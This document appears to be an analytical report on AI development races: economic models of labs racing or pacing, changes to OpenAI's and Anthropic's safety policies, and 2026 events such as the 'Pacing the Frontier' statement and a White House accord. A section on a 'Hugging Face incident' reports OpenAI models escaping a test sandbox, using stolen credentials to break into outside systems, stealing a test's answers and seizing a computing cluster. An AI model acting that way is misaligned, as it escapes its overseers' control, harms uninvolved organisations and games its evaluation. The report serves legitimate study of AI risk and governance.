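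Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and giving those that remain enough support to pursue safety as well as speed. That would ease the race but put AGI in fewer hands, which Katzke and Futerman fear. Dziuda also sees merit in a government project that puts safety first, since it could encourage private firms to be more cautious.

Gan finds a much larger effect from the number of firms. In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computers, so the industry's resources grow as labs join. Gan chose the parameters so that, with three labs, each puts 50% of its computing power into capability research. With two labs the share falls to 11%, and with four it rises to 95%, the maximum possible when each lab keeps 5% for safety. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four.

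Gan argues that labs in a larger group are less careful because each takes account of a smaller part of the danger it creates and has more rivals from whom it can take the prize. The calculation assumes that if all labs devote the same share to research, the industry's total hazard doesn't depend on how many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, labs may slow down in response, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

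Racing can also undo some of the benefit of extra precautions. In Gan's model, when every lab raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs put all the rest into capability research. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to about 54%, but the labs use part of the safety gain to move faster. A company could therefore devote five times as large a share to safety as before and still develop AI too fast.

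Competition doesn't always make firms hurry. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to release AI too early, but that a firm may also hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments. Waiting makes less sense if the first AGI could settle the race or kill everyone.

### What the companies have changed

These models show how a developer with certain aims should respond to a rival. Evidence of whether companies behave this way has to come from their testing and the rules they set for themselves.

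The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since it released GPT-4. A race would be expected to shorten reviews, but other things could too. OpenAI now combines automated tests with in-depth reviews, and automated tests can cover more cases in less time, so a shorter review doesn't necessarily miss more. Better evidence of pressure from rivals would be a review that OpenAI had scheduled for two months and cut to two weeks after a competitor's surprise release.

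The companies' written policies are more direct evidence of how rivals affect them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for models that could help cause severe harm, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

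The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It should stop two companies with the same rule from dragging each other down step by step, because neither could go below the other. But a third company without such a rule could still pull both down to just above its own level.

The condition about overall risk is easier to meet for some dangers than for others. If a rival's model already helps terrorists make a weapon, a safeguard on OpenAI's model may prevent little harm, because they can use the rival's instead. But a second AI that might escape its developer's control adds to the danger, however careless the first developer was. Read strictly, the clause should therefore rarely let OpenAI relax its precautions against loss of control. The clause shows that OpenAI expected a rival's behaviour to matter, but because it only gives permission, it is not evidence that the company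 has lowered a safeguard.

Anthropic has gone further and removed a promise to pause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company's old policy required it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the necessary protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic (2026) published a rewritten version without that commitment on 24 February. Firstpost reports that the company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive saw no sense in making commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

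This is the best evidence that competition has weakened a safety commitment, since Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason, but a company's own explanation can leave things out. A pause would also have cost Anthropic money, which is a less flattering reason to give than pressure from rivals. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also argues that fixed lists of required controls had proved too rigid, a reason unrelated to competition.

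Dropping the promise doesn't prove that Anthropic has become less careful in practice either. The new policy requires regular reports on the risk from its models and provides for outside experts to review them. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". So it dropped the promise before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up.

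Anthropic's reasoning is close to the result in *Racing to the Precipice*. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, just as the leader that insists on a safety of 0.5 loses to a follower with less than 0.3. The argument is sound if the rival really is close and less careful. But every company in a race has a motive to believe both, and if all of them do, they can all lower their standards even if none was reckless to begin with.

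The July 2026 version of the policy makes some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. These commitments apply to what it calls highly capable models, such as one that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good protections, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

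Neither commitment applies to a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is where the leader in the model takes the biggest risks. This may also be the most likely case, since the top American labs have released comparable AI systems about a month apart. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in situations its commitments don't cover, but it doesn't promise to pause.

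## When do rivals slow down, and when do they keep racing?

Anthropic's commitments depend on what its competitors do, and those competitors are watching Anthropic. The models in the previous section leave this out, because each developer in them chooses its precautions only once. Real developers can slow down, see whether a rival follows, and speed up again if it doesn't. Several economists have modelled races in which timing matters, but they disagree about whether a developer would slow down if the danger grew, mainly because they make different assumptions about what happens to a developer that waits.

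### When waiting gives no protection

Suppose two countries can each launch an AGI that may be misaligned. An aligned AGI would win a large prize for the country that launched it, but a misaligned one would ruin both countries. A country that expects its rival to launch anyway gains no safety by waiting and gives up its chance at the prize. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that both countries may therefore race to launch even when each expects the launch to do it more harm than good.

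Let V be the value of the prize, a the chance that the AGI is aligned, D the cost of ruin to each country, and I the cost of launching. If the winner takes everything, a country can expect:

Launch first: aV − (1 − a)D − I

Let the rival launch: −(1 − a)D

The loss from ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. Launching first is better than coming second whenever V is above I/a, but it is worth more than nothing only when V is above the higher threshold of (I + (1 − a)D)/a. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

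For example, suppose the chance of alignment is 80%, the cost of launching is 8 and the cost of ruin is 100. The suicide region then covers prizes worth 10 to 35. If the prize is worth 20, the expected value is −12 for launching first and −20 for letting the rival launch, so each country would rather be first. If the cost of ruin doubles to 200, the lower limit stays at 10 and the upper limit rises to 60. A worse disaster therefore widens the range in which launching is a mistake, without discouraging either country from launching first.

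Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to stay at peace. It expects to suffer the damage of a nuclear war only if it strikes, so a first strike becomes less attractive as that damage grows.

The danger can speed up a developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a country gives its own AGI an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's 75%. If the loss from ruin is 100, the smallest prize for which it would launch first falls from 10 to 3.75. If the loss is 200, it would launch first even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". If the country is right about its rival, launching first is the better of its two options. But both countries can believe they are the more careful one, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

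Tan also doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race, because learning that ruin would be worse than expected doesn't change the comparison. But developers might also learn from such a disaster that alignment is harder than they thought. If the chance of alignment fell from 80% to 50%, the prize needed to make launching first attractive would rise from 10 to 16. This increase is small, since the prize would have to exceed 116 to make the launch worthwhile in itself.

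### If the rival might wait too

The comparison assumes that the rival is about to launch. If both countries waited, each would get 0, which is better than the −12 from launching first. Suppose a country thinks that, if it waits, its rival will launch with probability q. Waiting is then worth −20q, which is better than launching first if q is below 60%. If ruin is worth −200, launching first is worth −32 and waiting is worth −40q, so waiting is better if q is below 80%.

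Greater danger therefore favours restraint, unless the rival is certain to launch. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given because the race is already under way. This assumption is reasonable for the last days before a launch, but poor for a period of several years in which two countries can watch each other. The comparison also covers only a single moment, so it omits the value of the time that waiting would give both countries to make their systems safer. Tan leaves that value to later research.

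*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with a model in which a country can reduce the danger by holding back. Each of two countries either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses to make its system safe. If they think losing control would be bad enough compared with the value of winning, both pause out of self-interest. If they think it would be somewhat less bad, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do so. Under some conditions, the leader pauses and the follower races, because the leader has more to lose from a catastrophe and the follower sees a chance to overtake.

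The 15% is a rough choice, based on surveys that asked researchers about various bad outcomes. The assumption that a pause removes the whole risk is generous, since Kokotajlo isn't sure that even a decade of human work would solve alignment.

Tan would make waiting more attractive by changing what the countries stand to gain. In the example, if the runner-up received about 42% of the prize, neither country would want to launch first until the prize was worth 60, the same point at which they would launch if they decided together and counted the ruin of both. But a promise to share is hard to enforce against a country that has just gained a decisive strategic advantage. A developer could instead pay a deposit that it would lose if it launched without a safety certificate. To have the same effect, the deposit would have to be twice what one country would lose from ruin. Tan admits that nobody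 could pay this but thinks a smaller deposit would still help.

### Keeping pace with safety

Fudenberg and Koh's model gives both sides more time to react. Two firms each choose how fast to develop, from 0 for a pause to 1 for full speed, and can change speed at any time. The safety threshold rises at a speed g between 0 and 1. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard that would permanently end their profits.

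When a firm develops at full speed, its own profits grow at a rate α and its rival's shrink at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, each one's profits therefore grow at α − β. If both pace themselves to stay exactly at the threshold, profits grow at g(α − β), which is slower but safe. Let r be the rate at which the firms discount future profits, and let the hazard above the threshold be a constant λ. For two firms that start level at the threshold, each unit of current profit is then worth:

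Both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Both race: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

The hazard acts like extra discounting, because a firm can't count on profits that a disaster may wipe out. Pacing is worth more when its denominator is smaller, which means when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

As an invented example, suppose α is 40% a year, β is 30%, r is 15%, and safety advances at half of full speed. Racing then adds 5 percentage points a year to profit growth, so the two firms do better by pacing if the hazard is above 5% a year. At a hazard of 10%, pacing is worth 10 years of current profits to each firm, and racing is worth 6.7 years.

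The firms may still race, because the formula compares what the two can do together. When both slow down, each loses some of its own growth but suffers less from its rival's. A firm that slows down alone loses growth and gets nothing in return. Against a rival that always races, racing therefore remains the best reply until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 20% a year in the example.

| Hazard above the threshold | In the example | What the firms can keep up |
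|---|---|---|
| Low: below (1 − g)(α − β) | Under 5% a year | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Middle: between the two limits | 5% to 20% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| High: above (1 − g)α | Over 20% a year | Pacing, but not racing everywhere |

In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down but its rival doesn't, so the firm has to race after all once the rival catches up. It ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, but that loss is enough to keep both firms racing. They might slow down if each believed the other would too.

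Even when the hazard is high, firms may keep racing if they act too late. With a hazard of 10% a year and the other numbers as before, two firms already above the threshold would wait for safety to catch up only if that took less than about 3.2 years. With a hazard of 20%, they would wait up to about 5.2 years.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less growth by staying at the threshold. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, the limits in the example would fall to 2% and 8% a year, so racing would no longer sustain itself at a hazard of 10%. The firms in the model care only about their own profits. They would be more willing to pace if they also cared about the other victims of a disaster.

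### Progress that rivals can't see

A firm that is pacing needs to know whether its rival is doing the same. AI companies usually have stronger models internally than the ones they sell, so a rival may learn of a burst of progress only months later. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed delay, L, between developing a capability and releasing it. A firm can secretly switch to full speed and gain a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. If the delay is a year and safety advances at half speed, the lead equals six months of full-speed work. The rival can then race too, but it never catches up.

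The prospect of a race deters a firm from cheating, but less so when the firm can build a lasting lead before the race begins. How much delay the firms can tolerate depends heavily on the hazard. With the numbers used above, pacing can survive a delay of up to 3.3 years if the hazard is 10% a year, but only about eight months if it is 6%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

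In the model, a hidden system does no harm until its developer releases it. This makes secrecy look safer than it is, since an AGI could escape or be stolen before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

Armstrong and colleagues modeled a race in which each team chooses only once, so no team can answer a rival's restraint with its own. They found that teams could become more reckless when they knew one another's capabilities. When firms can respond to one another, information also lets them reward restraint and punish cheating, which weakens the finding as an argument against openness.

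*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop only once, permanently. The danger comes from building stronger systems, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, which comes earlier when the danger is greater. If they learn of each other's decision too slowly, both may keep racing until a disaster happens. In the paper's example, this would require an average delay of more than 15 years if one unit of time is a year. AI companies learn about each other much faster than that.

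Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop is a more serious obstacle, and faster news doesn't always help with it. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes more than about two years and four months to arrive, the firms can still agree to stop on the same day, because waiting for proof would mean a long and dangerous delay. If the news takes between about seven months and two years and four months, each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon follow. The problem disappears in this example if each firm puts the chance above about 12%, so a modest amount of trust can help more than somewhat better monitoring.

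### The price of one more month

Gan asks how much safer a month's delay would have to make the world before a lab accepted it. Safety research continues during the delay, so every later system is less dangerous. Let M be the reduction in total hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole takeoff, if every lab delayed by a month. Suppose N labs are equally advanced and one of them considers delaying alone.

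Its own system accounts for only 1/N of the danger, so its delay cuts the total hazard by M/N. In return, it receives everything it hopes to earn a month later, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate. It also becomes less likely to win the commercial prize. Each month of head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by a proportion k, so a month's delay lowers the lab's chance of winning by k(N − 1)/N, in relative terms. Only a part of its expected earnings, p, depends on winning. The lab therefore accepts the delay if

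M/N ≥ r + k(N − 1)p/N

Multiplying by N gives the hurdle that the safety gain has to clear:

M ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p

Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a k of 7.5% and a p of one half. The hurdle is then about 8.3% a month: 0.25% from discounting, 0.5% because each lab counts only a third of the danger, and 7.5% from the contest for the prize. A racing lab would therefore wait a month only if the same delay at all three labs would raise the chance of survival by about 9% in relative terms, in which case its own delay alone would raise it by about 3%.

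Under a common rule, all the labs wait together, so nobody's odds of winning change. The labs also count the whole safety gain. The hurdle is therefore only r, or 0.25% a month, a thirty-third of the racing hurdle.

A contest can have this effect without being extreme. With a k of 7.5%, a lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

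### One lab's restraint and a common rule

The table gives results for a takeoff that carries a 75% risk if labs race, a figure from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Every lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research.

| What the labs do | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
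| One slows almost to a stop | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at the others | Differs by lab | 57% |
| All follow the best rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| All stay at 5% | 5% | 33 months | 40% |
| Each decides alone, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| All follow the best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

When one of three labs slows almost to a stop, risk falls by 27% as much as it would if the same restraint applied to all three. The other two slow down a little because they have one fewer serious competitor, but they keep racing each other. This result is more encouraging than that of *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a leader that takes extra precautions can lose the race to a more dangerous rival. Still, the reduction in risk is small given that the company gives up nearly all of its capability research.

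The best common rule is close to a complete halt. The halt doesn't last forever because computing power in the model doubles every six months whatever the labs do. By the end of the 69 months, the labs have almost 3,000 times as much as at the start, and 0.06% of that is more than the racing labs used for research at the beginning. If chip production also slowed down, the takeoff would take longer.

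The AI Futures Project's proposal to set how companies divide their computing power is a practical form of common rule. It allows at most 5% for capability work, which corresponds to the 40% risk in the table. The risk would be lower than that in this model, because the proposal also reserves 25% for safety research. The project notes that requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers would amount to a pause.

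Gan finds that removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if each lab first had to count all of the danger it created, removing the contest would close only 39% of the gap, so the 91% can't be attributed to the contest alone. The two causes reinforce each other, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger gives every advantage of speed three times as much weight.

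### How much depends on the assumptions

Nobody has measured most of these inputs. The 18 months and the 75% are the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then chose the value of k that would make them do so. The 8.3% is therefore the pressure that would explain such a fast race if the danger were that great and the labs knew it. It is not a prediction of how hard labs will race.

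If full-speed development carries a 25% risk, the results are less dramatic. Gan again chose k so that racing labs use half their computing power for research, and the hurdle is 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. The common rule cuts the risk from 25% to 3.8%. It allows 0.72% of computing power for capability research, which by Gan's formula makes the takeoff last about 48 months. Removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if done first and 20% if done second.

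In every case that Gan reports, racing labs go faster than they would under a common rule, but how much faster varies a great deal. If the prize were a quarter of what the labs have at stake instead of half, and k stayed the same, the risk from racing would fall from 75% to 49%. The value of delay also depends on how much researchers learn during it. If they learned nothing, a month's delay would only add a month of living with a dangerous system, and labs wouldn't slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

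Takeoff speed matters for a similar reason. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each extra month with a dangerous system adds more risk. If a full-speed takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, no value of k would make labs settle on putting 50% of their computing power into capability research. With k at its original value, they would put in 95%, the most the model allows.

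The model also leaves out what labs earn from customers during the takeoff. This income would give a lab another reason to shift computers away from research, although better AI systems might also bring in more customers.

### If every lab published at once

Gan suggests that labs could be slowed down without a limit on speed if they all published their capability findings as soon as they made them. Every lab would then work from the same knowledge, so a lab that did more research would bring its rivals forward by the same amount and gain no head start. Its research would also make every lab's system more dangerous, and it would have to count all of that added danger. The hurdle for a month's delay would fall to 0.25%, the same as under the common rule.

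The result holds only if labs publish everything immediately. A lab that can publish a month late has a month's head start, which restores some of the incentive to race. A lab could also publish nearly everything but keep its best discovery to itself, so someone would have to check that nothing was withheld. Today's open-weight models don't come close to this standard, because a developer releases a finished model and can keep its current research private.

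Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the same publications and might not publish their own research, and terrorists, who could misuse what the labs published. Its result therefore supports openness among inspected developers, which is roughly what Plan A proposes, more strongly than it supports publishing everything to the world.

### Why a pause between countries may not last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same takeoff model to a leading country and a follower six months behind. It adopts the AI Futures Project's estimate that the follower would need 12 months to catch up if only the leader stopped. Both countries can gain if they both pause, but each is also tempted to advance in secret. As with two firms, they may still race even when a pause would be better for both.

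The pause holds only while each country would have time to discover and answer a secret advance. That time shrinks because both countries keep adding chips that a secret project can use. In the model, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. Deterring a secret advance therefore takes more and more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating.

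If both countries also did an equal, verified amount of safety research, the pause could last about 25 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last about 32 months, but if it cost twice as much, the countries couldn't sustain a pause at all. These estimates depend on assumed gains and costs for each country, but all fall well short of the five-year pause in Plan A. The catch-up time shrinks because computing power grows, so limiting the supply of new chips would address the cause more directly.

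### Does greater danger slow the first mover?

In these models, greater danger usually makes rivals slow down, as long as waiting makes the world safer. Only in Tan's model does the size of the disaster not affect who launches first, and that model assumes the rival will launch anyway with the same risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, so as the hazard grows, pacing first becomes possible and then constant racing becomes unsustainable. Between those two points is a wide range where the danger is great enough to justify slowing down but not great enough to make it happen.

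In Gan's model, greater danger makes each month of delay more valuable but doesn't change the hurdle, so labs slow down. The 25% case doesn't show this effect because Gan adjusted k to keep the racing labs at the same speed. With the original k, the hurdle would still be 8.3% a month, but a month's delay would be worth only 1.7%, so the labs would have reason to speed up as much as they could. For the same reason, labs race faster when safety research becomes more productive or when they devote more computing power to it.

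If the system a developer already has is severely dangerous and researchers are learning little, the developer might speed up instead of slowing down, hoping that a stronger AI will be easier to control.

These models all assume that rivals roughly agree on the size of the hazard. Suppose that in the pacing example, one firm estimates the hazard at 10% a year and the other at 3%. The second firm's estimate is below the 5% limit, so it prefers to race whatever the first does. The first firm's estimate is in the middle range, where the best response to a rival that always races is to race. It therefore races too, even though it believes the hazard is twice the level at which both should slow down. In this case the pace depends on the less worried firm, and a warning that convinces only the more worried firm does not change it.

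## Have developers been able to hold back?

In 2026 the leaders of the top AI companies said publicly that development was going too fast, so the year is a partial test of whether they can slow down. The US government had already shown it could interrupt them. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). But those measures limited access to finished models, and the companies could keep training new ones.

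### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype it never meant to release, had escaped their sandbox during a hacking test. The models found a previously unknown software flaw that let them onto the open internet, then used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's production systems, where they stole the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and told the police days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing, Nolan reports. The models also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The think tank IFP adds that several copies worked together and took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

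OpenAI deactivated the prototype and stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks) for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

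A second warning had come on 7 August, when OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. The OpenAI Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI therefore slowed work on Astra, possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

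Under the new precautions, automated monitors read the models' internal activity and escalate anything suspicious. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. With the same number of computers, a company that monitors its models this way gets about a sixth less work out of those models than a rival that doesn't.

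OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning, first to a limited group of organisations. It was the first model the company had rated Critical, and OpenAI limited access to the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The slowdown lasted about as long as the 30 days between the releases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It shows that a company can slow down alone for a few weeks, but it is weak evidence about whether one could do so for the months or years that most plans for safety work require.

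OpenAI also had reasons of its own to stop. Its AI models had broken into other companies' computers, and continuing unchanged would have exposed it to more such incidents. The models of racing predict more trouble when a developer has to bear the whole burden of a delay that mostly protects other people. OpenAI also wrote the rule that slowed Astra, and its leaders can reject the advice of the internal safety group that applies it. In late September, The New York Times reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

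### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked Washington to support work with other countries on technical and political tools for controlling the speed of that research, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

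akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that evening, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,300. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. An early count collected by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the share of staff who had signed at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and its DeepMind lab. He noticed few signs of support from xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies.

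Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for a slower pace with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. By the end of July, the two companies agreed that the world might need a way to slow AI development, but neither had promised to use one.

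Soares of MIRI thought the statement was far too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of killing everyone, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also doubted that security measures would work against a self-improving superintelligence. thezvi agreed that the situation was worse than the statement implied but thought its vagueness was deliberate and wise, because people who disagreed about the size of the danger could all sign it.

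"Pacing" doesn't specify what a government would do. IFP calls the term vague and proposes a conditional version. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and at what level. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computers from that research into safety work or into getting existing AI to more users. Progress might still be much faster than it is today. Because a limit that nobody can check would mostly restrain honest developers, IFP also wants the government and industry to build a data centre that inspectors could fully verify, and to test monitoring hardware.

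### The calls of September

Astra's release increased the pressure. Three days later Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, said he was leaving because both his company and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the administration's answer the same day. Axios reported that he said "We can't pause" because the Chinese wouldn't, and if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". This is a good objection to the United States pausing alone, but the employees had asked for tools that would let countries slow down together and check on each other. thezvi thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. Bessent was also predicting China's response before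 anybody had made it a serious offer.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown, independent auditors and international rules. He wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon agreed on social media, according to Isaac's New York Times report, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026). Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026).

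The agreement was remarkable, since these men lead companies that compete fiercely for the same customers and staff. But a post on social media doesn't commit a company to a pace, and the company loses nothing if its rivals don't act on the post. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, two firms can both prefer a slower pace and still race because neither expects the other to slow down. Public statements could help by changing these expectations. To be convincing, though, they would need to come with something a rival could observe, such as the company postponing a training run and letting outsiders confirm the delay.

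### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump prefers to "AI". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord has four layers of controls and audits:

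1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during both training and use. They should also keep it from hacking into systems in ways nobody intended.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that somebody acts on them.

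The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

Gan concludes that the accord wouldn't slow the race. In his model of three competing labs, each still decides how much computing power to spend on capability research, and each gains as much as before from getting ahead. Audits could still make the race less dangerous. If they made safety research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at the labs' old speed. But the labs respond to the lower danger by going faster, so it falls only to 66%. In the cases Gan calculates, this acceleration cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. A law that made all four layers compulsory would have the same weakness, because each lab could still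 choose its speed.

Gan's model leaves out that audits might slow a company down because the companies agreed to fix what their auditors find. Repairs can take time, as OpenAI's two-week pause showed. If an auditor found that a training environment was insecure, the company might have to stop using it. But the accord has no penalties, so the company could also keep training while it worked on the problem. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so a rival might never learn that one of them had stopped.

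The accord's defenders expect it to build trust and make companies more accountable. Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Huang said that safety is how companies earn trust, and David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord's text says that turning its terms into law might eventually make sense, and companies that had already hired auditors and set up board committees would find such a law easier to follow. These are reasonable hopes for better controls, but they give no reason to expect any company to slow down.

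The companies' other news that day showed how much they could gain by moving quickly. OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more independent, including a new personal assistant. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay would ease some of the pressure from shareholders, but Basu also reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

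### Models that stay inside the company

A company can hold a model back from customers and still use it. On 8 September, five days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revealed that it had a more powerful, unreleased model, which had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The models on sale that week were therefore not a reliable guide to how far AI had advanced.

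On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought more work would solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

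Anthropic's point matters here because the dangerous window opens when the first AGI exists, and the company that builds it may not tell anyone. Suppose a company reaches AGI, uses it internally for four months and then announces it, while its nearest follower is six months behind. Governments and the public would then have only two months before there is a second AGI. If the first company never releases the model, they might not learn that AGI exists until the follower releases its own.

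An unreleased model can also do harm. The prototype that helped to hack Hugging Face was for internal research only, and Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. A company that withholds its best model can also use it to help build the next one. Its slower releases would look cautious from outside, even though its research might be going faster than ever. IFP warns that a growing gap between internal and public models could give one company great economic power, or a large advantage in hacking and persuasion.

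Withholding a model keeps customers from misusing it and followers from copying it by training on its answers. But rivals who know that a company has a better model in private have to guess how much better it is, and they may race to close a lead that is smaller than they think. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of hidden progress makes pacing hard to sustain, so holding back releases can make it harder for companies to agree to hold back research.

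### A limit and how to measure it

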